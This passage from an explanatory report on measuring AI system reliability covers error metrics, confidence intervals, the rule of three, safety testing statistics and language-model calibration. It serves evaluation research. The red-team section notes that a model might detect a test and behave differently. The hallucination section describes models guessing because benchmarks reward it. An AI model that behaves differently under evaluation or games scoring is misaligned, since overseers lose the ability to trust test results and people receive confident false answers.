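| Precision | undefined | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.5% | 79.7% |

The useless program has the highest accuracy, the strict detector has the highest F1 score, and the cautious detector has the highest balanced accuracy. Precision also depends on how common melanoma is among the people tested, so the precision measured at a specialist clinic would not hold for the general public.

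The cautious and strict detectors could be the same model with different cut-offs. Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody picks the cut-off above which the app raises an alarm. Lowering the cut-off finds more melanomas but causes more false alarms. Developers often report AUC, the ranking measure from the study of criminal faces, because it does not depend on a cut-off, so it does not show how many melanomas the app will miss at the cut-off a hospital uses.

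### The value judgements in an accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that whether a model counts as accurate enough depends on four choices: the metric, the balance between metrics, the test data and the threshold for acceptance. They argue that each choice involves a judgement about which harms matter.

Accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. But a false alarm leads to some anxiety and an unnecessary appointment, while a patient with a missed melanoma may go untreated. A developer can allow for this by counting each miss as U false alarms. The cautious detector's errors then add up to 2U + 499 false alarms and the strict one's to 8U + 60, so the cautious one is better if U is above about 73. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using such a factor assumes that people can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service,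 which is ethically controversial. But a hospital that picks the strict detector without naming a figure is still, in effect, treating a miss as no worse than about 73 false alarms.

Developers who use several metrics also have to decide how to balance them. The general F-score gives recall more weight as its parameter β increases, but the effect is not linear and is hard to interpret. People often describe β = 2 as giving recall twice the weight of precision. With that setting, the strict detector still scores higher than the cautious one, 0.39 to 0.15, although it misses four times as many melanomas. Reporting precision and recall separately, which Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider more transparent, avoids the choice of β, but someone still has to decide how to balance the two when setting a minimum for each.

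The choice of test data determines which groups a test can reveal errors for. Developers commonly use *stratified sampling*, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in the test set as in the whole dataset. As characteristics are added, there are soon too many combinations for the data to cover. For example, two sexes, five ethnic groups, six age bands and two diagnoses make 120 combinations. Developers often match each proportion separately instead, so a test set can have the right shares of women and Black patients but hardly any Black women. Someone also has to decide whether less obvious differences, such as the type of camera, matter enough to balance.

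The acceptance threshold is the most obvious value judgement, because it sets how much harm people will tolerate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show how it depends on the system's role. An app that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should do better than dermatologists, but a less accurate app may be good enough to assist general practitioners who see everyone else. "As good as a dermatologist" could mean as good as the average dermatologist or the best one. If nobody carried out the check before the app, there is no existing performance to compare it with.

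The AI Act leaves all four choices to the provider, but its documentation rules require providers to justify their metrics and to report accuracy for specific groups of people. These choices don't make accuracy figures arbitrary, because once someone has recorded them, another team can check as a matter of fact whether the detector found 18 of the 20 melanomas.

### What an average hides

An overall rate is an average weighted by group size, so the X-ray software could be right on 95% of all scans but on only half of the children's. Separate figures for each group reveal such a weakness only if each group has enough cases. In the example with 20 melanomas, a group with a tenth of the patients would have about two, and its measured recall could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Developers also cannot report results for a group if nobody recorded who belongs to it, such as people whose melanomas have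 an unusual shape.

Averages also don't show how severe the errors are. Two detectors may both miss 2 melanomas out of 20, but they are not equally safe if one misses early melanomas that a doctor could still treat after the next check-up and the other misses advanced ones. A separate limit for severe errors helps, but such errors tend to be rare, so a test of ordinary size may contain one or none.

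### How precise is a measured rate?

Statisticians express the uncertainty due to chance as a *confidence interval*. If they repeated a test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, at least 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. For a detector that finds 18 of 20 melanomas, the 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%, so the result is compatible with a detector that misses almost one melanoma in three.

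With larger numbers, a good approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the measured rate and n the number of cases. A recall of 90% measured on 200 melanomas has a margin of about four percentage points either way, and on 800 melanomas about two. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. For recall, n is the number of melanomas, and if only one mole in 500 is a melanoma, a random sample would need about 100,000 moles to include 200 of them. Developers therefore usually collect extra melanomas, which is fine for measuring recall but makes precision look better than it would be in use.

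According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, *bootstrapping* is the most common way to calculate intervals in machine learning. The developer draws many new test sets at random from the existing one, computes the metric on each, and sees how much it varies. This doesn't work when the original test set has no failures, because the new sets won't have any either, and the calculation will give a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

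### The rule of three

Surgeons had a similar problem when they reported series of operations with no deaths. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication that has not yet occurred can still happen, and recommended a simple formula now known as the *rule of three*. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

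The derivation takes three steps. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the failure rate at which a spotless test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

and for small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

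Suppose a hospital wants evidence that its X-ray software puts fewer than one in 1,000 large collapsed lungs at the bottom of the queue. It needs 3/0.001, or about 3,000, scans of large collapsed lungs, and the software must not put any of them at the bottom. (The exact number is 2,995.) Scans without a large collapsed lung do not count, because the software cannot make this error on them.

The limit of one in 1,000 means that software with a failure rate of one in 1,000 or higher would have had at most a 5% chance of passing this test. It is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be much lower. Nor does it mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below one in 1,000.

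With one failure in n trials, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n. If one of the 3,000 scans failed, they would support only a claim of one failure in 630, and the hospital would need about 4,700 scans to support the original claim. If the developer fixes the fault and continues testing, the earlier scans no longer count in full, because they tested a different version of the software.

Drug regulators require the same calculation when a side effect does not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The calculation also works for subgroups such as older patients, but n is then the number of older patients, so the limit is higher.

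Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to eight sets of prompts that developers use to test the safety of language models. If a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in one of these sets, AdvBench, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or 5,700 harmful answers per million similar requests. Seven of the eight sets have the 299 prompts needed to show that a failure rate is below 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to show that it is below one in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing AdvBench without a failure.

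The 95% standard is only a convention. Kaur shows how to derive a standard from the harm a wrong decision would do. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to fail on 1% of prompts, which would be unsafe, or on 0.5%, which would be safe. The regulator would then need to see 915 prompts without a failure to approve the model. If the two rates were 0.01% and 0.005%, the regulator would need more than 92,000. The number of test cases therefore depends partly on a value judgement, as the acceptance threshold does.

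### Failures that happen once in a billion hours

For some systems, people require failure rates far below one in 1,000. The most frequently quoted requirement, for civil airliners, allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, do not consider this excessive. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year lifetime, a system that just meets the requirement has roughly a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

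By the rule of three, showing a failure rate of one in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion hours without a failure. That is around 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for 1,000 copies running day and night. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, obtained similar figures in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

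Testers usually fix faults as they find them, so they can try to extrapolate from how quickly a program improves. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment. As programmers removed six bugs from one program, its chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to below 0.1%. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and those that remain are increasingly hard to find. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

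Driverless cars face the same difficulty at a less extreme failure rate. In 2013, human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they match that rate. Dividing 3 by the rate gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

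This assumes that no deaths occur. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to be involved in about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without any would be enough for those. The distance required also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock mention that car makers sometimes use 50% for vehicle components, and at that level 64 million miles without a death would be enough, compared with 422 million at 99%.

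These figures concern what a developer can show before release. Cars in service accumulate miles much faster than a test fleet, and their crash records are a different kind of evidence. But by the time those records exist, the public has already been exposed to the risk that the test was supposed to measure.

### Using other evidence to reduce the testing

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have evidence from its design, similar products or mathematical proofs about parts of the program. Bayesian methods let them use this evidence. An assessor starts with a *prior*, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results.

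Littlewood and Strigini reached a pessimistic conclusion even with Bayesian methods. They found that if an assessor has no prior information and a system runs for t hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours. A much shorter test is enough only if the assessor was already almost convinced that the system was that reliable. Past success with similar products rarely justifies that much confidence. If a company's development method has worked on all n earlier projects, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it works on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still about 8%.

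Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, were more optimistic about driverless cars. Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, lets the assessor make a limited statement, such as being 90% confident that a car meets its design goal, instead of specifying a complete prior. It then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement. In an example from the earlier conference version, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), showing that a car is as safe as human drivers takes 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

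The reduction in test miles comes from the prior. The formula of Zhao and colleagues gives 69 million miles if the assessor is 90% confident in advance that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers. With 80% confidence the figure is 144 million miles, and with 50% it is 273 million, which is hardly any reduction. With 95% confidence it is zero, because the assessor already has the confidence that the test was meant to provide. The method therefore shows how much other evidence has to establish, but somebody still has to produce that evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from a simple, separately verified safety system that can stop the car.

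The prior also helps much less if the test goes badly. In the conference version's example with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 10 to 20 times more miles than the other methods. The results apply only to the software version tested, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that developers will need some road testing for each new version.

An assessor with no prior evidence must still choose among several neutral priors, which give different results. After n trials without a failure, a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, gives an upper limit of about 3/n. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.9/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicting advice and recommends using all the available information openly. That seems right when failures are rare, because there is then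 too little data to correct a bad prior.

Simulation provides more test cases rather than more prior evidence. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 the driverless car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Driving 10 billion simulated miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show a death rate 36 times lower than human drivers', but only in the simulated world. To apply this result to real roads, the developer has to assume that the simulator includes the situations that cause fatal crashes, in about the right proportions. If an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the simulator omits some of those situations, no number of simulated miles will remove that doubt.

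In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. Confidence now depended more on whether the test equipment and the procedure for deciding which answers were correct could be trusted. They also said that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the available evidence, although it was commonly believed that they had set a fixed numerical limit. A simple shutdown system, for example, might support a much stronger claim than air traffic control software.

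A tester can also concentrate on difficult cases. Suppose a child runs in front of a car once every 10,000 miles, and a developer stages 3,000 such encounters without an accident. The rule of three gives an upper limit of one accident in 1,000 encounters, or one in 10 million miles. On the road, 3,000 encounters would take 30 million miles. But the calculation is right only if the developer knows how often children run into the road and if the staged encounters resemble real ones. It also covers only this type of accident. A claim about all accidents would require a complete list of dangerous situations, and the situations missing from the list are likely to be the ones nobody has prepared for.

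For language models, experts often search for failures by adapting each prompt to the model's previous answers. Kaur calculates that this can be very efficient. Suppose that an expert's procedure breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The model would have to pass about 4,400 fixed prompts in a row to provide as much evidence, if unsafe models fail on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on half as many. But a procedure that breaks 90% of both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails to break a new one.

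This argument requires testers to know both percentages. They can estimate the first by trying the procedure on models they know to be unsafe, but this assumes that the new model would behave like those models. A model that detects a test and behaves differently would make the result look more reassuring than it is. Testers must also count an expert's whole search as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the last answer and so is not an independent test.

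### Wrong labels and dependent cases

Confidence intervals account for chance in the selection of cases, but not for errors in the answer key. Suppose that X-ray software is wrong on 0.1% of scans, that the radiologists' labels are wrong on 1%, and that these errors are unrelated. The software will disagree with the labels on about 1.1% of scans, which is about 11 times its true error rate. With 100,000 scans, the 95% interval runs from 1.03% to 1.16%, and adding scans only narrows it around the wrong figure. The measured rate can also be too low if the software learned from similar labels and makes the same mistakes as the radiologists.

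If a judge detects only half of the failures, the upper limit from the rule of three doubles, so 3,000 apparently faultless answers support a claim of at most one failure in 500, not one in 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that its failure rates were particularly sensitive to the boundary between a safe answer and one that should have been a refusal. The researchers checked 100 of the judged answers by hand. By the same rule, even if such a check finds no mistakes, the judge could be wrong about 3% of the time, which is far too often for a test of failures that happen once in 1,000 answers. The researchers recommend an additional check focused on borderline answers.

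The formulas also assume that trials are independent, which they often are not. Ten photographs of one patient's moles contain less information than photographs of ten patients, and many safety prompts are variations on the same template. Statisticians estimate the loss with the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of cases in a cluster, such as photographs of one patient, and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 153 independent prompts. The upper limit for a model without failures would then be roughly 2%, not 0.57%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the clusters for the final figure.

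The model card for Claude 2, an early language model from Anthropic, shows how hard it can be for outsiders to make such a correction. Kaur notes that the card reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not state how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Nobody can therefore calculate the rate per response from the card, although that is the rate that matters to users.

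Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a sudden change in driving conditions that causes a driverless car to make several mistakes in a row. An error can also corrupt a program's internal state and make the next error more likely. They found that assuming test results are independent is sometimes harmless but can make reliability claims too optimistic. In some of their scenarios, a test with a few failures justified more confidence than a test with none. This can happen because a long run without failures may mean either that the system is reliable or that conditions stayed easy, while a few isolated failures are evidence that failures do not come in long series.

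Some published results include too little information for any of these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in AI developers' reports. One result from OpenAI came from repeated attempts at a single task, which are not independent samples of different tasks. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the task's difficulty. Because of rounding, a reported 0% could also mean either four failures in 1,000 trials or none in 20. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, no failures in 20 trials is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 14%.

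## What does a calibration score show?

An error rate shows how many of a system's answers are wrong, but not which ones. Many systems also give each answer a *confidence*, an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. If these estimates are accurate, a hospital can act on the high-confidence answers and have a doctor check the rest. *Calibration* is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. For example, if a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

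### Three scores and two systems

The most common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is the average confidence of all answers in the bin. A perfectly calibrated system has an ECE of 0.

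The *Brier score* does not need bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p in each answer and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower scores are better. *AUROC* measures *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It applies the AUC measure to right and wrong answers, giving the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

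Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. System A assigns 70% confidence to every answer. System B assigns 95% confidence to 70 answers, of which 65 are right, and 20% confidence to the other 30, of which 5 are right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.025 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.88 |

System B has the worse ECE but is far more useful. A doctor who checks its 30 low-confidence answers will find 25 of the 30 errors. With System A, the doctor has no way to choose which answers to check, and checking 30 at random would find about nine errors.

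System A's perfect ECE is also easy to obtain. A system can get an ECE close to zero by always stating its overall accuracy, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. ECE can also rank systems in the wrong order. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that is right half the time. A method that assigns 75% to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one separates them perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25, which is worse than the ECE of 0 for a method that assigns 50% to everything.

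The Brier score avoids this because it rewards both properties. Statisticians split it into three parts:

Brier = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Resolution is how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy. Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy. System B's score is 0.001 − 0.122 + 0.21, or about 0.09. System A has no calibration error but also no resolution, so its score is 0.21.

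AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. If System B gave 99% and 90% instead of 95% and 20%, its AUROC would still be 0.88, even though only one in six of the answers at 90% would be right. A developer therefore has to report calibration and discrimination separately, along with accuracy.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

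Many predictive models output a probability for each case. For language models, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe three sources of confidence, which can differ for the same answer.

The first is *token probabilities*. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the product is 0.68. Because longer answers get lower products, testers often take the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.88. The choice of formula changes the confidence by 20 percentage points in this example. Token probabilities also apply to one particular wording, but many different strings can express the same answer, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to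 Homogenization*.

Testers can also ask the model to give its confidence as a number. This *stated confidence* is available even when the developer keeps token probabilities private. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, and found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. But the models had reasoned in writing before answering, and once a model has written "the answer should be C", the token C is very likely to come next, whether or not it is correct.

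The third source of confidence is the system's behaviour, such as hedging or declining to answer. Users see this kind of confidence most often, but someone has to decide what probability a phrase like "I think" stands for.

A model's calibration score also depends on how testers ask for its confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash. They recorded the confidence each model stated with its answer, then asked it in a separate step how likely that answer was to be correct. For DeepSeek, the ECE was 0.03 with the first method and 0.13 with the second. Rewording the second question without changing its meaning moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold. If a hospital sent answers below that threshold to a doctor, the wording would therefore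 affect which answers the doctor saw.

A model can also appear poorly calibrated because it misunderstood the question. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 questions about future events from Kalshi, an American prediction market. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 69%, but ECE ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a confidence below 50% only once. Yet it must often have answered "no", because only 40% of the events happened and it was right on 65% of the questions. It was apparently stating its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen.

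If so, much of GPT-5.2's high ECE comes from scoring confident "no" answers as confident "yes" answers. Nel's other figures fit this explanation. In the calibration analysis, GPT-5.2 was right only 34% of the time at confidences of 90% or more, but in a separate count of its errors, it was right about 72% of the time in almost the same range. It was still overconfident, though by much less than its ECE suggests.

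### Bins, labels and subgroups

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a system assigns 62% confidence to 50 answers, of which 36 are right, and 68% to another 50, of which 29 are right. With bins ten points wide, all 100 answers fall into one bin with an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 65%, so the ECE is 0. With bins five points wide, the system's confidence is ten points too low in one bin and ten points too high in the other, so the ECE is 0.10.

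Using many narrow bins creates a different problem, because the accuracy in a small bin can differ from the true rate by chance. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so these differences do not cancel out. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 answers, spread evenly over ten bins, its ECE will be about 0.10 on average. An ECE therefore means little unless the developer also reports the number of answers and how they were binned. Newer variants smooth over the bins, but Subramani and colleagues show that they still cannot distinguish a perfect set of confidences from one in which every confidence equals the overall accuracy.

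Wrong labels distort a calibration score more than an error rate. A correct answer given with 99% confidence but marked wrong looks exactly like an overconfident error. Meyer and colleagues found that automatic scoring had marked several correct answers wrong, for example because they gave only a surname. After they corrected these and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and its calibration looked substantially better. Each model still had only eight or nine errors, too few to estimate AUROC precisely.

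A system can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for a subgroup. Suppose the X-ray software that was right on 95% of all scans reported 95% confidence for every scan. Its ECE would be 0, but a doctor looking at a child's bedside scan would see a confidence of 95% when the chance of a correct result was 50%.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in the same way. In the study by Michael and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 had an average confidence of 64% on logic problems from a law school admission test but got only 35% right. On reading questions from a college admission test, its average confidence was 73% and it got 95% right. If the two results were averaged with equal weight, the model would appear overconfident by less than four percentage points, despite the large error on each test.

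### How well calibrated are current models?

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to their main analyses in advance. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so none is from the current generation. On average, their stated confidence was 88%, and they answered 79% of the questions correctly.

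This gap of nine points depends heavily on the difficulty of the questions. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the *hard-easy effect*. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, they asked models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex, who had already reached a given age, would die. The models also had to state their confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probabilities came from official life tables. The models' average confidence that a guess was within one year was 34%, while the true probability was 10%. Their average confidence that it was within 20 years was 81%, while the true probability was 92%.

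Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. A developer can therefore make the same model look overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated by changing the mix of hard and easy questions. The score describes the model on a particular set of questions, so a deployer needs a score from questions about as hard as its own cases.

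The effect was much weaker in models that reason at length before answering. Their average ECE on the lifespan questions was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the other models. Some of this advantage may come from memory, because over 70% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of drawing on the life tables. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers excluded answers with any such signs.

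More recent models have been tested by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, published in July 2026. Their benchmark has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. These are some of the results:

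| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

The study's main conclusion is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is thin, because the two leading Brier scores differ only after the third decimal place and the differences between the top three models' ECEs are within the variation between runs. The result for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is clearer. It was newer than many of the other models but by far the worst calibrated, so a deployer can't assume that a recent release is better calibrated. Not every model was overconfident, since Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four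 categories.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report that five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with an honest confidence of 25%, which gives a Brier score of 0.1875. This sounds worse than it is. The guesser scores well because it is wrong three times out of four and its stated confidence is low. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the five with 0.191, but a system with its accuracy of 67.3% that stated 67.3% every time would score 0.220. Its confidence therefore did carry information about which answers were right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fails this fairer comparison too, since always stating its own accuracy would have given it 0.247 instead of 0.367.

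Independent studies like these matter because developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports or model cards of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. The two researchers call their review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The earlier GPT-4 report did document how training on human feedback affected the model's calibration. Such training generally makes calibration worse, even when accuracy improves, so a calibration figure from one stage of training does not hold for the next.

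Leaving out calibration scores saves little work, because they need only a confidence and a right-or-wrong judgement for each answer, and most benchmarks already supply both. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score. Free text is harder to score because a long answer may contain both true and false statements. For agents, a single figure for the final result can hide an earlier misjudged step.

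### Does scoring by accuracy encourage guessing?

One explanation for overconfident answers is the way benchmarks score them. The best-known version of this argument is in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), first released in September 2025 as *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Hallucinations* are plausible but false statements that a model presents as fact.

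Kalai and colleagues first prove that initial training, in which a model learns to predict text, produces errors even if the training text contains none. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. In a simplified setting, if a certain share of these facts appear only once in the training text, the model hallucinates on at least roughly that share of questions about them. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model will invent at least about 20% of birthdays. This result assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to texts match how often they occur. Calibration of this kind therefore makes errors unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern.

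Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the second part of the argument is that benchmarks discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Developers who select models by accuracy will therefore tend to select models that guess. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, although it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

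Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of L points for wrong answers, stated in the question. Guessing then earns p − L × (1 − p) on average, and declining earns 0, so a guess is worthwhile only if

p > L / (1 + L).

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 point, 75% with 3 points, and 90% with 9 points. A benchmark with such a penalty therefore tests whether a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be right.

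To test how scoring affects developers' incentives, researchers applied a simple safeguard to four models. Each model answered twice and declined to answer if the two answers were inconsistent. For GPT-5, this reduced wrong answers on SimpleQA from 44% to 14% but also reduced right answers from 49% to 42%. The safeguard therefore makes the model worse by accuracy alone, but raises its score from 0.05 to 0.28 if each wrong answer loses 1 point. When the researchers stated the penalty in the question, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than the zero they would have scored by never answering.

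These results show that accuracy scores penalise a useful safeguard, but they don't show that such scores are the main cause of hallucinations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating them empirically. Changing the scoring helps when a model gives a wrong answer because training rewarded guessing, but not when it does so because nothing in its internal state distinguishes that answer from a right one.

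OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the argument for a general audience, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can decline to answer. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) replies with an extreme form of the second possibility, that a language model has no mechanism for detecting that an answer lacks a factual basis, so no benchmark can teach it when to decline. In this form, the objection conflicts with the evidence. If models had no usable signal, the AUROC of their stated confidence would be about 0.5, but in the study by Meyer and colleagues it reached 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash. The signal is still imperfect. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three further attempts at the same question, so a safeguard that compares repeated answers would have missed them.

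In practice, models may abstain more often without adjusting to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased the rate, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. The threshold had little effect even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct. On a scale where 0 means the threshold had no effect and 1 means the models followed the rule exactly, they averaged 0.04.

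The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so Moon's result may not apply to them. Moon's result still shows that a high rate of "I don't know" is weak evidence of good judgement. A tester also has to check whether the rate responds to the stated stakes and whether the model would have got the declined questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and a model that responds well to explicit penalties may still guess when nobody mentions them.

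### Deciding when to defer

Calibration is most directly relevant to a requirement that a system indicate when it may be wrong, like the one in the European expert group's 2019 guidelines. A hospital can apply this requirement by accepting answers above a certain confidence and having a doctor check the rest.

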